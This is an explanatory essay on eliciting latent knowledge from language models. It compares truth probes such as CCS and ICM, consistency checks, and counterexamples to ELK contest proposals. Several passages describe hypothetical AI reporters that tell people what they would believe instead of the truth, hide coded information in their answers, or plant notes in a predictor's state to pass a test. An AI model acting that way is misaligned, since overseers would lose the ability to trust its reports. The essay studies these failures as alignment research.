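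In a third version, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The prompt gave examples in which Alice named the topics of short texts correctly, except when the topic was a company. It explained that she was an anti-capitalist who wanted to avoid saying "company". Half the test texts were about companies. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on these texts but did well on the others. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means remained accurate, and T5-FLAN-XXL did not show the effect.

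Matching words cannot explain this result, but the wording of the contrast pairs might. One version in each pair ended with the statement that Alice says "Choice 1", and the other with the statement that she says "Choice 2". If the prompt has already explained that she will avoid the correct choice, the statement that she says the wrong one is arguably true. A probe whose output matched Alice's answer may therefore have correctly classified a statement about what she says, rather than misclassifying her opinion as the truth.

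Farquhar and colleagues also tried three natural prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The plain prompt asked whether an answer was true. The second added an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths, and the third attributed that instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means.

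They argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such details. The instruction may instead have changed what the model computed. Burns and colleagues had warned that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the text is true, and a model may do so more when the prompt mentions myths. The result on TruthfulQA, which can separate truth from common misconceptions, depended on the choice of prompt.

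### How much work the consistency rule does

Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, pointed out that methods that ignore truth's logical structure do almost as well as CCS. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, PCA reached 97% of CCS's accuracy and another variance-based method reached 98%. If CCS relied on that structure to find truth, these methods should have done much worse. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would.

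Part of the explanation is that PCA on contrast pairs favours consistency without an explicit rule. Let X be the score that some direction gives the "yes" version and Y the score it gives the "no" version, both with an average of zero. PCA looks for the direction with the greatest variance in X − Y, which is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E denotes an average over the questions. The first two terms are large when the scores are extreme, much like the confidence term in CCS. The last term raises the total when X and Y have opposite signs, much like the consistency term. If every score is either 1 or −1, the variance is 4 when the two versions always get opposite scores, 2 when their scores are unrelated, and 0 when their scores are always the same.

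Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the same type of calculation that PCA uses, and got similar performance. CCS's performance therefore seems to come mostly from building pairs that differ only in the answer. Such pairs make any feature that changes strongly between the two halves easy to find, whether or not that feature is truth.

Other work from 2023 supports this conclusion. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth. Roger built several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. Roger's work also led Farquhar and colleagues to include probes with random weights as a baseline. This baseline matters because the researchers choose which end of a probe's scale means "true"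 by picking the one that gives the higher accuracy, so even a random probe scores at least 50%.

### What a paraphrase requirement would change

CCS compares the two halves of one contrast pair but does not penalise a probe for changing its answer when a question is reworded. Adding such a penalty would remove some of the distractors in these experiments.

| Signal a probe might find | Would agreement across rewordings exclude it? |
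|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of the prompt | Yes, if some versions remove or swap the word |
| Whether the answer repeats the word in Alice's opinion | Yes, if some versions use a synonym |
| Whether the answer agrees with Alice's opinion | No, if every version reports the same opinion |
| What most people would answer | No |
| The correct answer | No |

Designers could exclude Alice's opinion by deleting or changing it in some versions of the prompt. This would change the prompt's content, not just its wording, and they would first have to recognise that the opinion was a distractor. Popular belief would be much harder to exclude this way, because a model could infer it from its training even if the prompt didn't mention it.

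Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on several prompt wordings instead of one and found little overall effect. This does not show what a paraphrase penalty would do, because training on several wordings does not require a probe to give the same answer across them.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distractors in another way. CCS subtracts averages taken over the whole dataset, while Cluster-norm first groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts averages within each group. If the groups correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the average difference between them. Canavan and colleagues ran limited tests of the method in 2026 and did not think the results changed their conclusions about label-free elicitation.

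### Internal Coherence Maximization

A newer method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works with a model's predictions rather than a probe. Wen and colleagues use it to label a whole dataset so that the model can predict each label from all the others. They then train the model on these labels or put them in its prompt as examples. For a labelled dataset D, ICM tries to maximise

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

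Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and P is the model's probability for that label. I(D) counts logical contradictions between labels, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly chooses an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. If the change raises the score, the search keeps it. Otherwise, the search keeps it with a probability that shrinks over time. Examples can come up again, so the search can correct early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

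Labels for solutions to maths problems score highly if they all follow one concept that the model has learned, such as correctness. But that concept could also be "what most people believe". If all the labels in a dataset reflected popular opinion, a model that predicts popular opinion well could predict each label from the others.

The table gives the results, in per cent, for Llama 3 models.

| Task | Source of the correct answers | CCS | ICM | Training or prompting with labels |
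|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | The dataset's answer key | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | The dataset's answers and worked steps | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | Majority vote of four people | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Choosing the blog post written by a man | The authors' own reports | Not reported | 79.7 | 80.5 |

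Results on the Alpaca task cannot separate truth from human judgement, because a vote among people defines the correct answers. The maths test doesn't help much either, since people can check the solutions. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, a company's reward model scored its responses as highly as those of an assistant trained with human labels, but these scores do not measure whether its factual claims are true where people are mistaken.

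The blog task is more informative because human readers were right only about 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%, matching training on the correct labels. ICM could not have scored so well by reproducing the readers' judgements. This is good evidence that a label-free method need not be limited by what people would guess.

It does not show what would happen if a prediction of the readers' guesses were especially prominent in the model. The human score also comes from five annotators and 100 test examples, and an ideal reader who drew better inferences from the posts might have scored higher. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replicated parts of the work and found that the pretrained model scored about 75% on this task with zero-shot prompting. By that figure, the model's direct answers were already well above the human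 score, and label-free training had only a small gap to close.

TruthfulQA can distinguish truth from popular misconceptions, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that ICM's score on it is problematic because the consistency rule used the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if the answer key gave them the same label, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Under the rule, these must all be labelled true or all be labelled false, so a model that recognises one as wrong must reject the others too. It could reject a misconception in the same way, without recognising it as false.

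The leak may not explain most of the score, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule. ICM's answers still avoid common misconceptions better than CCS's do. But this result does not separate truth from the beliefs of well-informed people, because people wrote the answer key.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues defined a poem as better than its rival if it mentioned the sun, but did not give the model this rule. ICM did no better than guessing because nothing led the model to connect "better" with the sun. Any label-free method would be expected to fail here, but the result shows that success depends on which concept the task description brings out in the model.

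### Simpler methods and harder tests

Shrivastava and colleagues found that simpler methods achieve much of ICM's benefit. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. Random labels give no information about the answers, but the examples may have helped the model recognise the task and its format. A method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and enforced logical consistency closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

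Shrivastava and colleagues also had difficulty reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the blog task, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Without correct answers for comparison, a user would not know when to stop the search. They warn that the simpler techniques may fail where salient, consistent human beliefs are wrong, and their standard datasets do not test this case.

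Canavan and colleagues built harder datasets to study prominent features other than truth. They tested CCS, PCA, the method of reusing a model's predictions, and several other techniques. They did not run ICM, but reusing predictions gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. For the tests of prominent features, they used Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by 2026 standards.

In one test, the model had to identify the correct solution to a maths problem from a correct and an incorrect one. Stating in the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different grammatical tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the character's opinion had a larger effect because it was more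 salient to the model. As with Alice, the test separates truth from an opinion stated in the prompt, but not from a belief that the model must predict.

Another test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. With a prompt about factual correctness, this was still true of nearly every method. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes.

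This result shows that a clear request for truth may not be enough to make truth the signal a method finds. It does not directly show a method finding human belief instead of truth, because political leaning is not a credence. But a method could fail in the same way if popular belief were as prominent as political leaning was here. None of the datasets tests this directly, because none contrasts the correct answer with what people generally believe.

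Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods with the larger Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of maths problems and claims about political values, such as liberal or conservative positions. A good method should give high confidence on maths problems the model can solve and low confidence on the political claims, which have no agreed factual answer. The methods gave similar confidence on both. High confidence from a label-free method is therefore poor evidence that the model encodes the answer.

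### Do truth probes follow truth or popular belief?

Probes trained with labels can also show which signals a model represents separately. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that consistent directions for truth appear in capable language models but not in weaker ones. It adds that the probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and objective facts. When beliefs and facts agree on the test statements, high accuracy cannot show which one the probe detects.

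*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers label statements using human knowledge, so a probe may learn how they chose the labels rather than what the model represents as true.

A different test looks at statements the model gets wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes seemed to reflect whether the model believed an answer rather than whether it was correct, and their outputs helped predict whether the model would retract the answer. A direct translator should likewise report the model's beliefs, including mistaken ones. But the test does not compare the model's beliefs with what a person would believe, so the probes could still be tracking a mistaken prediction of human judgement.

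*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides the closest comparison with popular belief. It trains one probe to separate falsehoods that people in past eras believed from falsehoods that they did not, and another to separate truth from falsehood. The two probes' directions in the model's activations were nearly perpendicular, so a change along one direction has little effect on the other probe's output.

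This is evidence that a model can represent what people once believed separately from what is true. It does not show which of the two a label-free method would find, since both probes used labels. The paper also warns that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief. Past beliefs are an easy case, because people today know those beliefs were wrong. The truth labels came from present-day knowledge, so the truth probe might equally have learned what people believe now.

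## When rewording changes belief but not truth

The argument that agreement fits truth and predicted belief equally well assumes that a person's credence in a statement depends only on its meaning. Real people's credences can change with the wording, so an agreement loss would penalise a probe that predicted their answers exactly but wouldn't penalise a probe for truth. How much this helps to tell the two probes apart depends on whether a model could just as easily simulate a more consistent person.

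### Two names for one thing

Gottlob Frege raised the basic problem in 1892, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* illustrates it with Lois Lane, treating the Superman stories as fact. Lois works with Clark Kent and admires Superman, but doesn't realise that they are the same man. She believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. But "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" must have the same truth value, because they attribute the same property to the same individual. W. V. Quine gave a similar example in 1956, using descriptions instead of names. Ralph suspects a man in a brown hat of being a spy but does not suspect a man he once saw at the beach, because he doesn't know that they are the same person.

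*A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke, 1979) describes Tom, who accepts "Tully denounced Catiline" but denies "Cicero denounced Catiline", although both names refer to the same Roman orator. Suppose Tom's credences in the two sentences are 0.9 and 0.2. A loss that treated them as rewordings would penalise a simulation of Tom by (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49. It would not penalise a truth detector, since both sentences are true.

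Philosophers disagree about whether swapping the names preserves meaning. Frege held that a name has a sense, a way of presenting the thing it refers to, and that sentences containing names with different senses express different thoughts. On a view that Kripke traces to John Stuart Mill, a name contributes only the thing it names, so the two sentences about Catiline express one proposition. The premise is false of Tom if Mill is right, but on Frege's view the sentences differ in meaning, so Tom's credence may still depend only on meaning. The invariance argument doesn't depend on which view is right if it covers only sentences that the simulated person recognises as equivalent.

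Even a correct translation may fail this condition. Kripke imagines Pierre, who grows up in France, hears about London under its French name and accepts "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an unattractive part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating anything into French, and rejects "London is pretty". He doesn't realise that Londres and London are the same city. Pierre understands each sentence as well as other speakers of that language do, yet he rejects the English translation of a sentence he accepts in French.

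Designers using such cases would have to leave out sentences about belief. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, but it becomes false when "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman". A program that swapped names throughout a dataset would penalise an accurate truth detector on such sentences.

As with George Eliot and Mary Ann Evans, name swaps rule out a simulation of Tom, but not a simulation of Tom after he has been told that Cicero is Tully. The better-informed Tom could still share all the designers' other mistakes.

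### Consequences that people do not see

People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but many formal theories of belief imply that they do. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. One such theory identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the theory treats them all as a single proposition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 would then also believe that arithmetic is incomplete, meaning roughly that no suitable list of axioms settles every question about numbers. Most five-year-olds know that 2 + 2 = 4 but can't even entertain the claim that arithmetic is incomplete.

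The idealised human in the invariance argument has the same unrealistic ability. A theorem is true in every possible history of a situation, so this person gives it a credence of 1, however difficult the proof. A model that simulated this person would answer every provable question in mathematics correctly.

A simulated person who gets mathematics wrong must have missed some logical consequences. Such a person may give different credences to two equivalent statements, and a check that compares those statements would detect the difference. But to pass such checks, the person needs to be coherent only about the equivalences that training checks, which is much less than logical omniscience.

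### Framing effects

Psychological experiments show how much wording can change people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes described by the number of people saved. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme.

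Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the certain option, 400 people would die. The gamble carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. A model that predicted the share of people choosing it would output 0.72 for one wording and 0.22 for the other, and the squared penalty on that difference would be 0.25.

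The wordings may not be perfectly equivalent. "200 people will be saved" does not say what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. But Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect with gambles whose probabilities and payoffs they stated in full. In one version, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and chose before the game started whether that stage would give them a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. In the other version, players chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same options, because 80% of 25% is 20%. Yet 74% of 85 people chose the $30 option in the staged version, compared with 42% of 81 people in the other, even though one participant in ten would play for real money.

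Tversky and Kahneman compare such reversals to judging which of two mountains is taller, which should not depend on where the observer stands. But in both experiments people chose between options, and a preference is neither true nor false. Tversky and Kahneman's work on probability is more directly about belief.

### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow the rule that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. That answer cannot be right, because every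 feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Perhaps the students took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she was not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked other people to rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9, which gave them less reason to read the statements as alternatives. The average rating was 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for "bank teller and feminist", and 82% rated the second higher. In another study, physicians judged which symptoms a patient was likely to have, and an average of 91% broke the rule. When asked, 60 of 62 physicians said they had not assumed that a listed symptom would be the patient's only one.

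In another comparison, different groups rated two logically equivalent statements. "Linda is a bank teller" averaged 3.3, while a longer version, which adds that this is so "whether or not" she is an active feminist, averaged 3.9. The difference was statistically significant. Mentioning feminism, which fits the description of Linda, seems to have made the statement more plausible. "Bank teller and feminist" averaged 4.5.

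These ratings are not probabilities, but mapping the scale evenly onto 0 to 1 gives a rough idea of the penalties. The two equivalent statements would get 0.29 and 0.36, for a paraphrase penalty of about 0.006. "Bank teller and feminist" would get 0.44, which is 0.15 above the limit set by "bank teller", for a squared penalty of about 0.02. Both penalties are positive, so a model that predicted raw human answers would fail the checks. But they are much smaller than the 0.25 penalty in the disease problem, and might not matter in a noisy training process.

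The mistake was as common when the same people ranked both statements as when separate groups ranked one each. Probes score each text on its own, as the separate groups did, and a simulator built from one-off human reactions would reproduce the inconsistency.

### Simulating somebody more careful

People who make these mistakes often accept the correction. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 physicians their own violations, most seemed surprised and dismayed. One participant in the Linda studies acknowledged the rule and explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses broke the rule when they rated the two statements.

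Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the simple version of the Linda problem with 361 students. Some worked alone, and others could talk in groups of two or three before each person answered. Some received $4 if they answered correctly, and the rest received $2 regardless.

| | Wrong answers without a reward for accuracy | Wrong answers with a reward |
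|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

The students had no new information about Linda. They made their existing beliefs more consistent by putting in more effort and talking with someone. A model could avoid most of the penalty by predicting what people would say after such a conversation instead of their first reaction. But three people who all believe that we use only a tenth of our brains could discuss it, become more consistent, and still be just as wrong.

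The size of the original effect is also uncertain. Charness and colleagues found an error rate of 58% where Tversky and Kahneman had found 85%. When they removed the word "single" from Linda's description, the rate for people working alone without a reward fell to 36%. Consistency checks rule out a simulator of these raw answers, but the answers vary considerably with the circumstances.

### An equivalence that people would not see unaided

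Better checks would use equivalences that designers can prove but that people would not notice. Mathematics has many, including one for Mersenne numbers, which are one less than a power of 2. Consider the sequence that starts with 4 and continues by squaring each number and subtracting 2:

4, 14, 194, 37,634, …

For any odd prime p, the number 2ᵖ − 1 is prime if and only if it divides term p − 1 of this sequence. For p = 5, the number is 31 and the fourth term is 37,634, which equals 31 × 1,214, so the theorem correctly implies that 31 is prime. This is called the Lucas–Lehmer test, and in 2020 Manuel Eberl published a proof of it verified with the proof-checking software Isabelle.

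With p = 67, the theorem makes these two statements equivalent:

A. 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime.

B. 2⁶⁷ − 1 divides the 66th number in the sequence.

In 1644, Marin Mersenne wrongly listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime. It equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. A reader who trusts the list might give A a credence of 0.9 but have no reason to connect the sequence with prime numbers. The 66th term has about 21 quintillion digits, and a large number chosen at random is very unlikely to be divisible by 2⁶⁷ − 1, so the same reader might give B a credence of 0.01.

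| Signal | A | B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reader, unaided | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| The reader, told only that A and B are equivalent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The reader, after carrying out the test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credences are invented, but they show that a certified equivalence can heavily penalise predicted human belief. A simulator can escape the penalty by simulating a reader who accepts the theorem and still trusts Mersenne more than any intuition about the sequence. Such a reader raises the credence in B to match A, so the two answers agree but are both wrong.

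Designers could add training checks for every round of the test. There are only 65 rounds, and each consists of squaring, subtracting 2 and keeping the remainder after division by 2⁶⁷ − 1. A reader who accepted each piece of arithmetic would get a nonzero final remainder and have to reject both A and B. But the designers would then have a proof that A is false, and could have labelled it false directly.

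If a collection of logical checks, together with the facts people already accept, leaves open whether A is true, then some consistent set of answers gives A a high credence. The checks can exclude a coherent person who believes A only if, combined with those facts, they prove that A is false. On questions that nobody has settled, certified equivalences can still make a careless simulator less attractive, but they cannot separate a coherent mistake from the truth.

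### What a better-informed simulation costs

A model could pass any of these checks by simulating a more careful or better-informed person, though this may make the simulation more complex. Researchers often measure a solution's complexity as the length in bits of its shortest description, and assume that each additional bit halves the probability that training will find it. Under this assumption, if the added care or knowledge took 20 bits to describe, training would be about a million times less likely to find the solution.

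The raw simulator has an advantage here. A model trained to predict human text needs to represent people's errors, because the text contains them, so it can predict people's answers by reusing what it has already learned about people. To predict a coherent person's answers, it also needs a way to remove the errors.

The checks already penalise the raw simulator, however, so the comparison that matters is with direct translation. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post about joint work with Christiano, compares two models that describe the world and draw conclusions from it in the same way. The honest model translates a question into its own internal language, finds the answer and translates it back. The other looks for the conclusion "a human would answer this question with these words" and copies the words. Copying looks simpler, because the model can treat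 the question as a string of characters without working out its meaning.

The difference may disappear once the description includes the shared account of the world. An account that covers people should contain a lot about language, which the honest model can reuse. But if the account represents people only as networks of neurons, the information about language may be hard to extract. And if it describes how people reason, including their mistakes, the simplest translator may copy those mistakes. Consistency checks would penalise copied mistakes like those in the Linda problem, but not a misconception that the person holds consistently.

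Recognising the equivalences may add little to the length of the simulator's description. A direct translator has to pass the same checks, so a model that can pass them must already be able to recognise that A and B are equivalent. A simulator could use that ability and add one general instruction to tell the person about any equivalence the model has found, instead of a separate correction for each of a thousand theorems. Nobody has shown, however, that training would find such a simulator.

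The same post considers a prior, or built-in preference, that would reduce the penalty for consistency further. Part of the model specifies a condition, and the rest is drawn at random from the possibilities that meet it. The prior penalizes the model for describing the condition but not for satisfying it. It was meant to reduce the penalty for honest answers by requiring them to match human answers on questions that people understand. A dishonest model can get the same reduction, for example by requiring its whole account of the world to be consistent. Specifying "a person who passes the consistency check" could likewise carry only a small penalty. The prior is a theoretical proposal with several known problems, so we can infer little about ordinary training from this possibility.

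Giving the simulated person more information also makes the simulation less harmful. A person who received and understood all the relevant information the model has would give the same answers as a direct translator. A simulator remains dangerous only if the model gives the person only part of this information, for instance what it can prove but not what it has observed.

### Beyond mathematics and code

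Equivalent programs can also be used for this kind of test. Software can sometimes prove that a short, readable piece of code and a heavily optimised version always produce the same output. A reviewer might be 95% sure that the readable version never reports a negative balance, but only 50% sure about the optimised one. A model that simulated the unaided reviewer would give different probabilities for the two versions, which would expose it. If told that the versions are equivalent, the reviewer might give 95% to both, even if both contain the same subtle bug. No algorithm can decide whether every pair of programs is equivalent, so designers would have to use pairs they can prove equivalent.

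Some claims about the world contain enough arithmetic for a similar check. "The town's population fell by 20% and then rose by 25% of what was left" implies that the population returned to its original size, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Someone who doesn't do the multiplication might believe the claim but reject what it implies. But if the census figures behind the claim are forged, someone who multiplies correctly will still believe both.

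The drone operator who cannot interpret raw LiDAR data is in a similar position. If a laser pulse returns after 200 nanoseconds, the object that reflected it is about 30 metres away, because light travels about 60 metres in that time, there and back. An operator who saw only the timing would have little idea of the distance without a calculator. The timing and the distance are equivalent only if the sensor works. If somebody has tampered with the timer, the operator can calculate correctly and still get the wrong distance.

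Certified equivalences can therefore expose mistakes in reasoning from evidence, but they do not supply evidence that a person lacks. In the SmartVault, the owners can reason flawlessly from the video and still wrongly believe that the diamond is there. A convincing picture of a diamond does not logically imply that a diamond is on the pedestal, so a check for tampering would have to compare different situations instead of different sentences.

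## Comparing situations that look alike but differ in fact

A human simulator's answers can each look right on their own but together form a pattern that no direct translator would produce. Changing what happens to the diamond without changing the video changes the correct answer but not the simulator's. This is a separating transformation, meaning one that affects truth and predicted human belief differently. In the terms that Friedl and colleagues formalise, it changes a latent variable without changing the observable ones.

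Since people cannot label these cases, the proposals mostly reward or penalise patterns across many answers instead of marking single answers right or wrong. Several come from a 2022 contest for ideas about ELK, which drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. A prize did not mean that a proposal solved the problem. Under the rules in the Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning proposal had to survive every counterexample already published, but a new one could still defeat it.

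A counterexample in this literature is a possible world in which training would produce a bad reporter. It counts even if that world is unlikely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor thinks. The counterexamples below show that a method is not guaranteed to work, which is weaker than showing that it would fail on a real model. Most of them assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge.

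### Rewarding answers that vary

Suppose two plans lead to the same video of a diamond on its pedestal, but under one plan a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. Unlike a human simulator, a direct translator can give different answers in the two cases, so some contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. This variation could be measured during training by how hard the answers are to predict, or by how much they change when the predictor's internal state changes.

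The reward needs no labels, but any variation earns it. The Alignment Research Center answered with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a source of arbitrary numbers. This reporter works out what a person would believe after watching the video, then picks a possibility at random, weighted by the person's credences. If the person would be 97% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter might turn the internal state into a number from 1 to 100 and answer "stolen" when the number is 3 or less. Its answers can vary far more on things the video reveals nothing about, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Every answer fits what the person saw, but the variation is unrelated to where the diamond is.

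Robert Nozick argued that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* applies this account to ELK. The human simulator fails the first condition because it would report that the diamond was safe even after an undetectable theft. The random-seed reporter sometimes answers "stolen", but no more often when the diamond is gone than when it is safe.

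Demski reads Nozick's conditions as claims about probability, because reading them as claims about interventions gives odd results. A predictor that has seen the first domino in a row fall knows that the last one will fall too. If someone held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so on the interventional reading it never knew that the domino would fall. Demski concludes that people need a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's claim that it holds. People can measure that correlation directly only in cases where they know the fact, which excludes cases of undetected tampering.

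Even a direct translator's answers may not vary as the proposal assumes. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans that contain all the information needed to locate the diamond. With some reasonable predictor designs, a direct translator would still answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. Rewarding variation would then push training away from the direct translator.

### Rewarding answers that another model can use

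A refinement of this idea rewards the reporter for giving informative answers, measured by whether they help a second AI model with some task. In the most common version, the task is to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Answers from a random seed may in principle contain information about that state, but it could be too hard for a model with limited computing power to extract. The Alignment Research Center listed more prizewinners under this idea than under any other.

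The simplest way for the reporter to defeat it is to use a code. The reporter could answer "The diamond is safe" when some internal number is high and "Yes, it's still there" when the number is low. A person would read the two sentences as equivalent, but the second model could learn to tell them apart. Restricting the reporter to "yes" and "no" prevents this. Requiring its answers to be consistent with one another also makes it harder to send messages through made-up answers to questions people cannot settle.

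A more careful code would carry information in the choice between possible worlds. Many complete accounts of what happened fit the same video, and the reporter can pick the one that conveys the most to the second model. For example, it could use its answers about events on the far side of the Moon, because nothing in the vault depends on them. Designers could leave out such irrelevant questions, but they would still have to ask about tampering. When a person thinks tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle whether it happened, so the reporter can use that answer as part of the code. This counterexample requires that a reporter could find such a code efficiently, which the center regarded as a substantial extra assumption.

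### A screen that goes up faster and faster

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might steal the diamond while raising a screen that plays a film of the room, with the diamond in place, in front of the camera. If the screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt and the time halves with each new attempt, the tenth takes about two milliseconds. A camera that records 300 frames a second would catch the ninth screen on its way up, but the tenth could rise entirely between two frames.

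The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, and a direct translator would describe them in almost the same way. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine cases but reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth, because it infers the state of the world from the video. A small change in the world may change the video only slightly, but this inference can turn a slight change in the video into a large change in the conclusion.

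To discourage such jumps, training could find pairs of situations in which the predictor's activations are close and penalise the reporter for answering them very differently. It could focus on quantities that should change smoothly, such as the positions of objects. People would still have to label some visible thefts, because a reporter that always answered "safe" would avoid this penalty. Continuity would then extend the correct answer from the nine visible thefts to the hidden one.

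The weakness is in how closeness is measured. A predictor might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" would then change the activations only slightly but reverse the stated fact. The penalty would count against the direct translator for abruptly changing its answer, even though the change is correct. The human simulator could therefore be smoother than the direct translator.

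Designers might train the predictor to store its knowledge in a smoother form, but such a form may not exist, because small differences in the world can have large effects. A tiny difference in momentum can determine whether a ball rolling up to a ridge goes over or rolls back, which makes a large difference to its position a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center found no definition of continuity that avoided these problems, nor one that reliably made the direct translator smoother than the human simulator.

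### Pairs in which only one theft is visible

People could judge for themselves which situations are close. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for two situations with nearly identical actions and videos, where tampering is obvious in only one. For example, two plans might overwrite the camera's memory with almost the same instructions, but only one makes the picture flicker. If the reporter describes tampering only in that case, people have reason to suspect that it reports what they can see.

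This comparison is easier to trust than one between activations, because it doesn't depend on how the predictor stores what it knows. But it requires a visible theft that resembles the invisible one. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center asked contestants to allow for a world without such pairs. In that world, some undetectable tampering has no recognisable similarity to detectable tampering, and nobody could turn its early steps into a detectable attack. Looking again later might not help either, because a thief could have completely disconnected the cameras and controls and replaced them with a convincing simulation, so that no further action would reveal anything wrong.

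### Changing the predictor's state

Demski's own proposal creates the second situation inside the predictor. Besides answering questions, the reporter alters the predictor's internal state so that the predictor computes as if something else had happened. People might start from an ordinary video of a safe diamond and ask what would follow if a thief had taken it. The procedure searches for the smallest change to the state that makes the reporter answer "stolen", then reruns every later part of the predictor's computation. The reporter answers further questions about the altered situation with no indication that it was altered, and people judge whether the answers make sense together.

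People can specify facts that a video does not show, such as a theft that leaves the video unchanged. A direct translator can in principle meet this request, since the predictor can represent a theft behind a hacked camera, but a plain human simulator cannot, because it answers "stolen" only if the video gives a person reason to think so. People would not need to know how such a theft could work, so the test could cover attacks too complicated for them to plan or follow.

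Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* also describes a reporter that would defeat the test. It reserves part of the predictor's state for notes. When people ask it to alter the state to include a theft, it writes a coded version of "suppose the diamond was stolen" in that part and changes almost nothing else. When it answers questions, it reads the note and predicts what a person would reply after watching the video and hearing about the theft. The Alignment Research Center adds that the search for the smallest change would favour this reporter, because writing a short note can change the state much less than representing a realistic theft.

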